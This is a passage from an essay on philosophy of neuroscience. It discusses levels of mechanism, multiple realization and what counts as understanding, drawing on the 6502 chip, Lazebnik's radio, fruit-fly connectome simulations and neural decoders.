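Here "do" means setting a variable by intervention. The equation must hold for every y compatible with x. In the building, X is the average temperature of each room and Y is the temperature of each cubicle. On the chip, X could be whether a wire is high or low, and Y its exact voltage. The voltage matters only because it determines whether the wire is high or low.

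The designers of the 6502 used noise margins and a clock so that each level of the chip could be described without every detail of the level below, but this stops working when the chip gets too hot. Nobody designed the brain to have levels that scientists could study separately, so researchers have to find out by experiment which details are irrelevant to which effects.

### Different mechanisms for the same job

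Philosophers have more often defended the independence of higher levels by appealing to multiple realization, the idea that different mechanisms can do the same job. Mousetraps with different designs can all catch mice, and neurons with different sets of ion channels can all produce spikes. In the 1960s and 1970s, Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor used this idea to argue that a type of mental state can't be identical to a type of brain state.

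William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in 1999 that the argument compares a coarse description of the job with a fine description of the mechanism. In the 6502's adder, for example, the odd and even columns are two realizations of the same one-bit sum. But if the description of the job also covers what happens when the incoming carry wire is stuck at a low voltage, the two kinds of column no longer do the same thing.

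Povich and Craver doubt that there is always one right amount of detail. If chess players replace a lost rook with a biscuit, it is the same rook for the purposes of the game but not the same piece of matter. Conditional irrelevance avoids some of this difficulty because it concerns a particular effect. It is also easier to test in a single brain, because the test involves changing the details in one system while holding the higher-level variables fixed. Multiple realization requires comparing different mechanisms, and researchers must still find out which one an animal has.

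### Two tests in neurons

Povich and Craver give a case in which the condition seems to hold. When a spike reaches a synapse, it raises the membrane's voltage, which makes the neuron release a chemical transmitter. The exact arrangement of ions and channels that produced that voltage affects the release only through the voltage. A neuroscientist who wants to know whether a synapse will release transmitter can therefore ignore which of the many possible arrangements occurred.

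A longer spike usually releases more transmitter, so X has to include how the voltage changes over time, not just whether a spike occurred. The condition still fails for the calcium channels at the synapse. Calcium that enters through them triggers the release, so their number and position matter even when the voltage is the same. The condition is much more plausible for the sodium and potassium channels that carry the spike along the fibre.

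The condition can fail for whole circuits because of ephaptic coupling. A spike drives currents through the fluid around a neuron, and these slightly change the voltage across the membranes of neighbouring cells, without any synapse. In 1940 Bernard Katz and Otto Schmitt showed that an impulse in one crab nerve fibre changed how easily the fibre beside it could be excited. A circuit diagram that includes every synapse and its strength leaves out how close together the fibres run. Two pieces of tissue could therefore match the same diagram and receive the same input, but spike at different times.

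Researchers could add the distances between fibres to their higher-level variables, but the higher level would then include anatomical detail it was meant to leave out. It is still uncertain how much interference between fibres matters in a working brain. Neighbouring wires on the 6502 also interfere with each other, but its gates discard the interference before it can change a bit. A neuron close to its threshold lacks this protection, because a tiny change in voltage can determine when it spikes.

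### Coward's hierarchy of descriptions

Coward (2024), in *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena*, argues that scientists could understand the brain in much the same way as engineers understand computers, even though the two work very differently. No engineer can think about trillions of transistors at once, so engineers switch between thinking roughly about a large part of the system and precisely about a small one. Coward thinks this is possible because computers consist of modules that exchange much more information internally than with each other, and because descriptions at every level use the same two kinds of process: instructions and the reading or writing of data.

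He proposes that the two kinds of process in the brain are detecting a condition and recommending a behaviour. At the highest level, the cortex detects conditions, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, add up the recommendations and select the behaviour with the most support. At the lowest level, a cortical neuron detects a condition when its inputs exceed a threshold. The weight of its recommendation is the strength of its synapse onto a neuron in the basal ganglia.

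He applies this to someone who is asked, "What happened at your traffic accident?" The words activate cells in the cortex that have often been active when the person heard or saw such things. This activity serves as a recommendation to activate other cells that were active with them during a past unusual event. If the basal ganglia select the recommendation, the hippocampus and nearby areas help to reactivate many of the cells that were active during the accident, and the person can describe it. He counts releasing information from one part of the brain to another as a kind of behaviour.

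Coward also explains why brains should be organized this way. Natural selection favours animals that get by with fewer neurons, learn new things without disrupting what they have already learned, and survive damage. Giving every ability its own neurons would prevent interference but require far too many neurons. Fewer are needed if abilities share them, but then changing one ability can disrupt another. He argues that modules are the compromise, and that this is why both computers and brains have them.

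The 6502 raises doubts about his account of computers. In Newell's description, the medium changes between levels, from voltages to bits to symbols. It is a stretch to say that a NAND gate carries out an instruction or reads data. Engineers can still translate between the levels because they know which voltages count as 1 and which gates make up the adder. If they don't rely on a shared vocabulary to do this, finding one for the brain would not be enough to translate between its levels.

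His evidence for modules in the brain is mostly anatomical. For example, there are more connections within the cortex than between the cortex and other structures, and more within one area of the cortex than between areas. He uses the number of connections to estimate how much information is exchanged. But a single connection can have a large effect. The one carry that passes from column 3 to column 4 of the adder changes the sum by 16. To show that a region is nearly independent, researchers would have to measure how much the rest of the brain affects what the region does.

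His two terms may also be too general. Anything with a threshold, including a thermostat, can be said to detect a condition. The proposal would be more convincing if experimenters could change which cells detect a condition, keep the condition and the recommendations the same, and find that the animal's behaviour didn't change. Coward reports no such experiment. He also relies on his own earlier work for several of his main steps, including the claim that selection forces brains into this form.

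The account makes some predictions. Coward thinks the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, stores sequences of steps that a person often uses, so that the basal ganglia don't have to select each step separately. If so, damage to the cerebellum should slow the recall of events but not abolish it. Testing this would be useful for understanding the cerebellum's role, but it would not show that the same two processes occur at every level.

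*Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, a paper on the physical traces of memories, treats circuits and groups of cells as simplified models of a system whose structures overlap and interact across several levels of composition. If this is right, researchers may be able to translate between some descriptions of the brain, but not to arrange them all in a single hierarchy like Coward's.

### Do levels exist at all?

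In *New research tools suggest a "levels-less" image of the behaving organism* (2022), Bickle, De Sousa and Silva propose giving up levels altogether, including levels of mechanism. They base their case on experiments by Shen and colleagues on how mice link memories. Each mouse explored one box and then, hours or days later, another. Two days after that, it received a mild shock in the second box. Mice that had explored the boxes 5 hours apart later froze in both, although they had not been shocked in the first. Mice that had explored them 7 days apart froze only in the second.

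The explanation involves molecules, cells and circuits. Neurons that take part in storing a memory are easier to excite for some hours afterwards, so a second experience during that time tends to involve many of the same cells. Shen and colleagues found that a receptor called CCR5 ends this period. Activating the receptor in the hippocampus stopped mice from linking boxes seen 5 hours apart, while mice without the gene for it linked boxes seen 7 days apart. The researchers also watched more than 300 neurons per mouse through miniature microscopes mounted on the animals' heads, and found that the missing gene prolonged the period in which two memories shared many cells.

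Bickle and colleagues conclude that scientists should stop picturing molecules, cells, circuits and behaviour as a ladder. They suggest nested circles instead, with molecules inside cells, cells inside networks and networks inside the animal. But nested circles still represent parts within parts, which is all Craver means by levels of mechanism.

Bickle and colleagues make a better argument with a hypothetical experiment. Removing the CCR5 gene helps mice to link memories. Suppose researchers removed it but also artificially kept two memories from sharing cells. Bickle and colleagues expect that the mice would fail to link them. They think anyone who believes in levels would have to say that a mechanism at the cellular level had overridden one at the molecular level, and explain how a higher level can act on a lower one.

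Craver can avoid this problem, because he denies that a whole and its parts act on each other as cause and effect. The experimenters would be intervening later in the chain from the receptor to the linked memory. Holding the adder's carry at 0 has a similar effect, since the gates that normally calculate the carry no longer influence the sum. The imagined result would even be some evidence for conditional irrelevance, because the receptor would make no difference once the overlap between the memories was fixed. A fuller test would also create overlap in mice with an active receptor and check whether they linked the memories after all.

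In *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels*, Potochnik makes the broader objection that philosophers and scientists have ranked things by composition, size, speed, mechanism, realization and abstraction, and that these rankings often conflict. In an old water system, for example, a soldered joint deforms very slowly but the whole system can fail suddenly, so the larger event is the faster one. A sodium ion can be part of an elephant or of a glass of salt water, so it has no fixed place in any general ranking. Potochnik thinks composition and mechanism nest some things inside others but don't produce levels that apply across different things. She sees Marr's levels as levels of abstraction that apply only to systems that process information.

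Eronen (2015), in *Levels of Organization*, likewise finds levels of mechanism "fundamentally problematic". In *No Levels, No Problems*, he objects that Craver and Bechtel have no plausible test for when two things are at the same level, and recommends talking about composition and scale instead. Craver agrees that "same level" means very little in his account, but doesn't think a mechanism needs such a test. An engineer can explain how transistors make up an adder without deciding whether the adder is at the same level as the decoder.

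Craver replied to the critics in *Defending Levels* (2022), the abstract of a talk. He called getting rid of levels an over-reaction and recommended distinguishing the word's different meanings. Levels of organization help explain natural phenomena, and Marr's levels describe one system from different points of view. He was less sure that it is useful to sort scientific research by the size of what it studies.

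In 2025 Craver returned to the subject in *Defending levels by trading waves for trees*. The waves and trees are two pictures of levels from the philosopher William Wimsatt. In the wave picture, the regularity of nature rises and falls with size, peaking at certain sizes such as that of the atom. In the tree picture, wholes branch into parts, and different wholes branch differently. Craver had already criticized the wave picture in *Levels*, on the grounds that things of very different sizes interact all the time, as when a 5-millimetre louse attaches to a 13-metre whale. The tree picture doesn't require regularity to peak at particular sizes, and its trees are close to what Potochnik calls nests.

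Much of this dispute is therefore about whether to use the word "level" for a nest. But Potochnik also disagrees on substance, because she doubts that the parts of complex systems are as independent as talk of levels implies. She thinks outside influences on a part are common and easy to miss, and suggests that networks might be a better guide. Ephaptic coupling supports her on this point, while transmitter release supports Craver, at least where the fibre's channels are concerned.

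*Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* points out a further difficulty in Craver's position. Craver holds that a part's function depends partly on the investigator's interests. But a part belongs to a mechanism because of what it contributes to some activity of the whole, so if functions depend on the investigator's perspective, levels of mechanism must too. On the 6502, the designers' plans and the reliability of the add instruction leave little doubt that the adder's function is addition. The hippocampus, however, contributes to both navigation and memory, and neuroscientists who start from navigation may divide it into different parts than those who start from memory.

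## When does having an explanation amount to understanding?

A person can run Space Invaders on the simulated 6502 and record the voltage of every wire without knowing that the chip contains an adder. If a stuck transistor stops the game, the record includes every step from the fault to the failure, but the person can read all of it and still not know what went wrong. Philosophers disagree about what this person lacks.

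Hempel considered understanding a matter for psychology. He accepted that explaining something to somebody means making them understand it, but he wanted an account of explanation that did not depend on the audience, just as a mathematical proof is valid whether or not a particular student can follow it. There are good reasons to distrust the feeling of understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write down how the devices worked.

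Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks replied in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2005) that understanding involves an ability as well as a feeling. They imagined an oracle whose predictions always come true, and argued that scientists who consulted it would have no understanding because nobody would know how the predictions came about. To understand, the scientists would need an intelligible theory, one whose characteristic consequences they can recognize qualitatively, without exact calculation. For instance, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure.

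An engineer can do the same with the 6502's adder. She sees at once which sums a stuck carry will make wrong, and by how much, while the person with the simulator has to run each sum to find out. The netlist and the engineer's account describe the same circuit, but only her account is intelligible, and only to people with some training. De Regt and Dieks accept that intelligibility depends on skill and historical period. Christiaan Huygens could not believe that gravity acts across empty space, but later physicists reasoned with the idea easily. Understanding is still more than a private feeling, because other people can check whether the engineer's expectations are right.

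Michael Strevens and Kareem Khalifa tie understanding more closely to explanation. For Strevens (2013), understanding a phenomenon means grasping a correct explanation of it. The person with the simulator has the materials for an explanation on a disk but hasn't grasped one. Strevens says little about what grasping is. Khalifa (2017) tries to account for understanding without appealing to a special ability, and treats it as a matter of degree. Someone's understanding improves as they know more of the relevant factors and how they fit together, and as this knowledge comes closer to a scientist's, which has held up in comparison with rival explanations. A student who has read that a carry is stuck understands the fault a little, but an engineer who has also checked the decoder and ruled it out understands it better.

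On all three accounts, the person with the simulator lacks understanding. The accounts differ on whether someone who reasons skilfully with a false theory has understanding.

### Can a false model give understanding?

On factive views, we understand something only if what we believe about it is true, or at least approximately true where it matters. On non-factive views, understanding can include idealizations, which are assumptions that scientists know to be false.

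Neuroscientists often use an idealized cell called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, gave the same one to all 127,400 neurons in a map of the fruit fly's brain. Its voltage v obeys

τ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

This is the equation for a resting cell with an input g added. The resting voltage v₀ is −52 millivolts and τ is 20 milliseconds. When v passes −45 millivolts, the model records a spike and returns v to its resting value, and input has no effect for 2.2 milliseconds. Each excitatory synapse that becomes active adds 0.275 millivolts to g, which then decays with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. Solving the equation shows that one such input raises v by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so about 160 must arrive together to make a resting neuron spike.

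Real neurons, unlike those in the model, have long branches and many kinds of ion channel, and they respond to chemicals that change how they behave. Yet the model's predictions were mostly right for the circuit that makes a fly extend its proboscis, or mouthpart, when it tastes sugar. Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model predicted that activating 11 of these types would make the proboscis extend, and was right about 10. It predicted that activating the other 95 would not, and was wrong about 4.

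Someone with a factive view can say that the false neuron is only a way of stating something true. Strevens argues that an idealization marks a factor that makes no difference to the result. On this reading, the model shows that this pattern of connections makes the proboscis extend whatever the shape of the neurons' branches. Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods". She thinks they help us notice features that a model shares with its target, and that we can't discard the false parts of what we understand and keep only the true ones. Potochnik, in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), argues that science aims at understanding rather than truth. In her view, people understand by picking out causal patterns, which are easier to see in a model that treats a system as if it followed them exactly.

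The disagreement affects what researchers have to show. On Strevens's reading, they need evidence for each result that the details their model misrepresents don't matter. They have some evidence for the response to sugar, since changing the strength of every synapse by 30 percent made little difference. They don't have it for a cell type called Phantom, which makes a real fly extend its proboscis when activated but doesn't produce this response in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which normally inhibits a third that drives the movement. In the model, no neuron spikes unless something excites it, so the second neuron is already silent and inhibiting it changes nothing.

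The false assumption of a silent brain does make a difference here, so the model doesn't give an understanding of what Phantom does. But the model's simplicity made the likely reason for its failure easy to find. Elgin and Potochnik describe well how scientists reach such insights. The insight here, though, is a claim about real neurons, and it is worth having only if it is true.

### Repairing a radio

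Philosophers' criteria are hard to apply in a laboratory, and scientists have proposed more practical tests. The best known is whether you can repair the thing. It comes from Yuri Lazebnik's essay *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), which inspired the chip study. Lazebnik studied how cells kill themselves. Researchers were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on the subject and seemed to understand it less the more facts they collected. His mathematics teacher had once advised him to test a method on a problem whose solution he already knew, so he chose a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components. He imagined how biologists would try to repair it, knowing only that it was a box that should play music.

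The researchers first get money to buy many identical working radios. They open them, sort the parts into families by shape and colour, and study what happens when the colours change. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios at close range with metal particles and examine the ones that malfunction. A lucky researcher finds a wire whose loss stops the music, and names it the Serendipitously Recovered Component. The wire is the only link to a long extendable object, which is named the Most Important Component. The researchers later find that this object has to be metal and that longer is better.

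A graduate student in another laboratory then finds a graphite object that the radio also needs, whose length hardly matters, and calls it the Really Important Component. The two camps argue, because some radios need one object and apparently identical radios need the other. Finally somebody discovers a switch that determines which of them matters. It becomes the Undoubtedly Most Important Component. (Readers who know radios will recognize two aerials and a switch between wavebands.)

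The biologists eventually catalogue every part and connection, and what happens when each part is removed. Sometimes this is enough to repair a radio. If a part is red in the working radios but black and smelling of burnt paint in the broken one, they can replace it. But some parts of a radio are adjustable, and a radio with several of them slightly out of tune won't play, even though every part looks right and every connection is intact. Lazebnik thought the biologists would fix such a radio only by luck, whereas a trained repairman could certainly fix it.

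He attributed the difference to language. Biologists drew diagrams with a favourite protein in the middle and arrows to everything else, while engineers used standard symbols with quantities attached, so any engineer could read a circuit diagram and calculate what the circuit would do. He admitted that his own radio was still broken partly because he had lost its diagram. When colleagues said that cells were too complicated for engineering methods, he answered that an approach that works badly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complicated one.

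A precise language does not seem to be enough for understanding, because the 6502's netlist is exact but doesn't label the adder. Lazebnik's engineers can also recognize familiar modules, such as an amplifier, in the diagram of a device they have never seen.

Being able to repair a device is an imperfect test of understanding it. Someone can fix a radio by replacing a burnt part, or a game console by swapping the whole processor, without knowing what the replaced part did. But an engineer may trace a fault to one broken carry wire inside a chip and have no tool that can reach it. Repair is the most convincing evidence of understanding when nobody can do it by comparing the broken device with a working one, as with the mistuned radio.

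### Replacing a part and building a whole

Jonas and Kording also mentioned the replacement test, which is whether an artificial part can take over from the original. They pointed out that some engineers are working towards such parts for the senses and for memory.

Someone could pass this test without understanding the adder. An experimenter could record the adder's output for every combination of inputs, store the results in a memory chip and wire the chip in the adder's place. If the memory is fast enough, the games will run, even if the experimenter never notices that the outputs are sums. An engineer who understands the adder perfectly could also fail the test if the only gates available for building a replacement were too slow.

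Even building the whole system doesn't prove that anyone understands it, because training has made it possible to build things that nobody understands. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation of a nematode worm's nervous system, which has about 300 neurons, to a simulated fly's body. They then trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. The researchers concluded that the exercise "teaches us nothing about either animal".

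They made it as a warning. Two weeks earlier, the company Eon Systems had announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain and released a video of the brain controlling a virtual body, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. Eon had also used training to join the parts together. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that any random network connected in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, the first author of the 2024 model and now Eon's head of engineering, conceded that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

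More demonstrations followed in September 2026, after the release of a new fly connectome. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined a virtual fly that plays a rhythm game. Its creator had trained it on a single track, and it made little use of what it saw. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) describes a more careful project, in which researchers kept the fly's wiring fixed and trained the strength of each connection until the network could add numbers such as 38 and 45. The network can now add, as the 6502 does, but its success doesn't explain how it adds, let alone show that flies can.

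The opposite case is familiar from astronomy. Physicists understand quite well why stars shine, and nobody can build one.

### Answering questions about changed conditions

Woodward's what-if questions are closer to what philosophers mean by understanding. But anyone with the simulated 6502 can answer them too, by holding a wire at 0 and seeing what the chip does. To distinguish an engineer from someone who can only run the simulation, we have to ask for answers without it, and this is a return to de Regt and Dieks's criterion.

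Chaotic systems complicate the test in both directions. In these systems, tiny differences grow exponentially, multiplying by about 2.7 in each Lyapunov time. Sanjuán (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science*, describes how Edward Ott and his colleagues trained an algorithm on data from an equation that physicists use to study turbulence. Without access to the equation, the algorithm forecast the system about eight Lyapunov times ahead, long enough for a small error to grow 3,000-fold. It is the closest anyone has come to building de Regt and Dieks's oracle, although its forecasts eventually fail. A physicist who knows the equation can explain why errors grow but may be unable to forecast as far without the algorithm. When the researchers combined the algorithm with a model based on the equation, they reached twelve Lyapunov times.

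Some neuroscientists would rather redefine "understanding". Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, argue that evolution has left brains too full of odd adjustments for people to work out a simple explanation by hand. They would count a neural circuit as understood when researchers can simulate its activity, predict the effects of silencing neurons or cutting connections, and generate artificial wiring maps that look like real ones. These are good goals and would be valuable in medicine, but the simulated 6502 already meets the first two. Under this definition, Jonas and Kording understood the processor before they began their study, and the word "understanding" would no longer distinguish what the engineer knows from what the person at the keyboard knows.

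### Might a brain have no short explanation?

The engineer's account of the chip is useful because it is short. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that anything comparable exists for a brain. They think meaningful understanding requires a compact description, at least so far, and compare two games. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go has perhaps 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably likely games, so a discovery that ruled out half of them would still leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹, and nobody has found a short set of rules for playing it well.

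Artificial networks that recognize objects raise the same problem. A programmer can define one in fewer than 100 lines of code, yet after training it contains millions of connection strengths. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily compress such a network below about 100,000 numbers, and people could not make sense of even the compressed versions. The complexity comes from the world. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that there is a song about red ones. No principle implies these facts, so a brain has to store them and similar facts about tens of thousands of other kinds of object.

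They recommend studying how brains develop and learn, because the rules for this may be much shorter than a description of the resulting brain. The human genome contains at most 6 billion bits of information, and a human brain has trillions of synapses, so the genes can't specify each synapse separately. They also reject a popular comparison between brains and gases. We can summarize a gas's behaviour by temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and their past quickly stops affecting them, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

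The argument is strong against the hope for a short description from which one could build a working brain, but weaker against explanations of particular things that brains do. Nobody could briefly describe every program ever written for the 6502, but a student can learn in a term how the chip runs any of them. Lillicrap and Kording allow for something similar when they separate principles from data, and they grant that there can be good models of simple reflexes, such as the one that steadies the eyes when the head turns. Their own recommendation is also limited, because knowing how a network learned to recognize cats doesn't explain why it mistook a particular dog for a cat.

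A system with many parts also doesn't always need a long description. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) includes a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers are enough to track it. However, its designers built it that way, and its neurons only add and scale their inputs. Some evidence suggests that training can sometimes find compact solutions too. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses networks that seem to memorize their examples for a long time and then abruptly start handling new cases, usually as their internal complexity falls.

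Mazviita Chirimuuta draws a more general conclusion in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024). According to Burnston's review, *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted* (2024), she thinks the brain is too varied and changeable to describe literally. Neuroscientists simplify it first in the laboratory, by studying a reduced preparation or an anaesthetized animal, and again in their theories. Early reflex theorists, for example, tried to explain all behaviour as combinations of simple learned responses, and their critics objected that reactions found in the spinal cord were no guide to the whole brain. She regards the patterns scientists find as reproducible but partly of their own making, so different simplifications give different pictures of the brain, which needn't combine into a single one. She would even consider counting predictive knowledge as understanding when the model itself is unintelligible.

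Burnston admires Chirimuuta's book but thinks it makes scientific ideas too simple and too fixed. She takes a mechanism to consist of discrete, unchanging parts, like a machine. Many mechanists, including Burnston, require only that a system can be divided into parts to some degree, and accept that the division may change with circumstances. He also objects that she assumes trained networks are unintelligible, although researchers are still trying to find simpler descriptions of them. His sharpest objection is to her outright claim that the brain could not be a computer, which is hard to reconcile with her view that every description depends on somebody's simplifications.

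### The simulated fly

Researchers can now try out these ideas on an animal, using whole-brain simulations of the fruit fly. The fly's wiring has become easy to run, and *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a network of 166,700 fly neurons onto a single reprogrammable chip. What we can understand by running it is a separate question, especially since Haueis and Slaby (2017) have argued that a wiring map is not a "complete description" of a nervous system, though people often treat it as one.

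Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used a map that includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord. Their network has 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses, and uses the same idealized neuron and the same values as the 2024 model. They linked it to a simulated body by two fixed rules, without training. In nine arenas with walls, the virtual fly reached 95 percent of the odour sources. When the researchers shuffled the connections but kept the number and sign of each neuron's links, it reached 18 percent. Critics of the trained flies had asked for this comparison with random wiring.

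The wiring explains why the virtual fly approaches odours at all but, as Minnick and colleagues acknowledge, not how it steers. One of the rules already turns the body according to the difference in odour between left and right. The network only supplies a number that determines whether the fly turns towards the odour or away from it, and how strongly. This number comes from the mushroom body, a region involved in learning about smells. In an arena with three odour sources, flies without a mushroom body reached none. When the researchers fixed the number by hand at roughly its normal value, the same flies reached all three.

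The researchers learned more from the tests without a body. They stimulated 15 pathways whose roles in behaviour were already known and found that, as a rule of thumb, a pathway can drive its target if it supplies at least about 2 percent of the target's incoming synapses. Someone who knows this rule can guess from the wiring map, without running a simulation, which pathways will drive their targets, so the model is intelligible to a modest degree. The 2 percent figure depends on the connection strengths and threshold the model assumes, and experimenters have yet to test it in living flies.

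Several failures were just as useful, because the simple model made their causes easy to trace:

- A large neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump failed to drive the motor neuron for the leg muscle. In real flies the two cells also have an electrical connection, which the map doesn't record. Adding a substitute by hand restored the pathway.
- A neuron called DNa02, which turns a walking fly towards its own side, turned the virtual fly the wrong way when the network was otherwise silent. In the animal it shortens the steps of the legs on that side, but a silent network has no leg activity to reduce. This is the same flaw that probably hid the role of Phantom.
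- About 68 percent of the mushroom body's main cells responded to any odour, compared with 5 to 10 percent in real flies. Most of them went on firing after the odour had gone, so "punishing" the virtual fly with no odour present taught it to avoid the odour anyway. Reducing the output of one class of synapse to 15 percent solved both problems.

A simulation can also be the starting point for a simpler explanation. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) simulated 4,604 neurons that control a fly's front legs. Nobody has measured most of these cells' properties, so the researchers drew them at random from plausible ranges and repeated the simulation many times. A steady signal from a single neuron, DNg100, reliably made the leg neurons fire in rhythm. To find out why, the researchers silenced neurons one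 at a time, removing each one the rhythm didn't need. In 62 percent of 1,024 attempts, the same three cells remained.

Two of the three excite other neurons and one inhibits them. The steady signal excites the first cell, which excites the second, which excites the inhibitory cell. After a short delay, the inhibitory cell quiets the other two and so loses its own input. It then falls silent, and the cycle starts again. A reader can follow this without solving an equation, and can see that slower cells would give a slower rhythm. The list of 4,604 neurons doesn't give a reader this understanding, though it was needed to find the three. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) likewise finds that huge simulations of mammalian brains are much harder to interpret than reduced models.

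The three cells do not fully explain walking. Using a map of a second fly, Pugliese and colleagues arrived at a circuit of four neurons, with a different inhibitory cell. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026) reports that Salil Bidaye and his team identified five neurons by tracing connections and stimulating neurons in headless flies. Only one of the five is among the three. The simulated circuit also failed to coordinate the left and right legs. Bidaye's team found neurons that may do this by inhibiting the circuit on the opposite side, and the group behind the simulation is now looking for such neurons in its model.

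## Does accurate prediction of neural activity bring understanding?

The fly simulations started from wiring maps, but most models that predict what neurons will do start from recordings. Researchers record many neurons while an animal looks at images or moves an arm, then fit a function to the data. In an encoding model, the function predicts a neuron's response from a stimulus or an intended movement. A decoder does the reverse, predicting the stimulus or movement from the neurons' activity. Brain-machine interfaces need decoders so that a person can move a cursor or a robotic arm by intending to.

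Machine learning has made both kinds of model much more accurate. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that neuroscientists have given up understanding to gain this accuracy. Her evidence comes from the motor cortex, which helps control movement, and from the visual system.

### Decoding the motor cortex

The population vector algorithm, which Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues published in 1986, assumes that each neuron in the motor cortex has a preferred direction. The neuron fires fastest when the animal intends to move that way, and more slowly the further the intended direction is from it:

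rate = b + k cos(θ − θ_p)

Here θ is the intended direction, θ_p the neuron's preferred direction, b its average rate, and k the strength of its preference. To decode a movement, the algorithm gives each neuron an arrow in its preferred direction, with a length equal to its rate minus b, and adds the arrows together.

Suppose there are only two neurons, one preferring down and the other left, and that b and k are both 20 spikes per second. If the animal intends to move 30 degrees to the left of straight down, the first neuron fires at 20 + 20 cos 30°, or about 37 spikes per second, and the second at 20 + 20 cos 60°, or 30. The first neuron's arrow therefore points down with a length of 17.3 units, and the second's points left with a length of 10. Added together, they point 30 degrees to the left of straight down, as the animal intended. Anyone who knows the method can see, without calculating,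 that faster firing in the second neuron would swing the movement further left.

The algorithm also wrongly assumes that preferred directions are spread evenly. If a third neuron behaves exactly like the second, the arrows add up to 17.3 units down and 20 left, and the decoded direction is 49 degrees from straight down instead of 30. This error mattered little when people used the decoder for real-time control, presumably because they could see the cursor drifting and correct it.

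Neurons fire irregularly, so a decoder that trusts every reading makes the cursor jitter. In 2006 Wu and colleagues introduced a decoder with a Kalman filter, which keeps a running expectation of the movement and lets each new reading correct it only partly. In a simplified form:

new estimate = expected velocity + K × (velocity read from the neurons − expected velocity)

If the expected velocity is 10 centimetres per second, neural firing indicates 18, and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 12. The filter still assumes a linear relationship between firing and movement, and it is nearly as easy to follow as the population vector.

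David Sussillo and colleagues then trained a recurrent neural network, an artificial network with feedback loops, to convert neural activity into movement without assuming what the neurons encode. In 2012 users reached targets faster with it than with a Kalman filter. A later version learned from large sets of past recordings and handled day-to-day changes in the neurons' responses better. But its builders could not describe, even roughly, how movement speed was related to the neurons' firing.

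### Predicting visual cells

Models of visual cells followed a similar course. The earliest, called linear-nonlinear models, worked much like the difference-of-Gaussians model, with an added step that converts the result into a firing rate. They predicted responses to dots and bars fairly well but failed on photographs. A second generation, including Heeger's normalization model, let neurons inhibit one another but still did poorly on natural images.

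Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image in one layer after another, did much better. In 2016 McIntosh and colleagues trained one on the responses of retinal cells to 25 minutes of moving images. Even when trained only on flickering noise, the network predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well, which earlier models could not do. In 2019 Cadena and colleagues found that convolutional networks also beat the best earlier models of the primary visual cortex.

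To compare the generations, Chirimuuta uses de Regt and Dieks's criterion, which requires that people can foresee a model's qualitative consequences without exact calculation. She identifies four features that made the older models intelligible:

- **Visualisability.** A simple circuit diagram can show how excitation and inhibition would produce the responses.
- **Theoretical articulation.** The model states an assumption about what the neurons do, such as adding up light.
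- **Linearity.** The output changes in proportion to the input, so the effect of a change is easy to foresee.
- **Functional transparency.** Someone can write down the function that turns inputs into outputs. In a trained network, this function is spread across the connection strengths.

Chirimuuta thinks the networks lack these features for the same reason that they predict well. The neurons compute a complicated nonlinear function, and a model that matches it closely has to be complicated too. Even if somebody extracted the equation from a trained network, it would have too many terms to see at a glance what changing one would do. She therefore expects the trade-off to last, and to arise wherever researchers try to predict a complex nonlinear system outside controlled conditions, though she doesn't claim that it holds throughout science.

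Researchers can use the networks to answer some what-if questions, since the networks predict responses to images the animal hasn't seen. But according to Chirimuuta, the networks don't help explain why the neurons compute this function and not another. Researchers could draw possible answers from the older models, for example that normalization reduces redundancy.

She concludes that the trade-off favours a non-factive account of understanding. The models that give understanding are false, and the accurate ones don't give it, so understanding can't require a true account. This step is weaker than the trade-off because it assumes that the older models gave understanding. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the motor cortex represents the direction of movement. If it doesn't, the population vector is easy to grasp but describes something the motor cortex doesn't do, and anyone who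 felt that it explained the motor cortex overrated their understanding, as people did with zips. If the motor cortex does represent direction, a defender of the factive view can say that the model gives understanding because it is partly true.

### Understanding a model and understanding a brain

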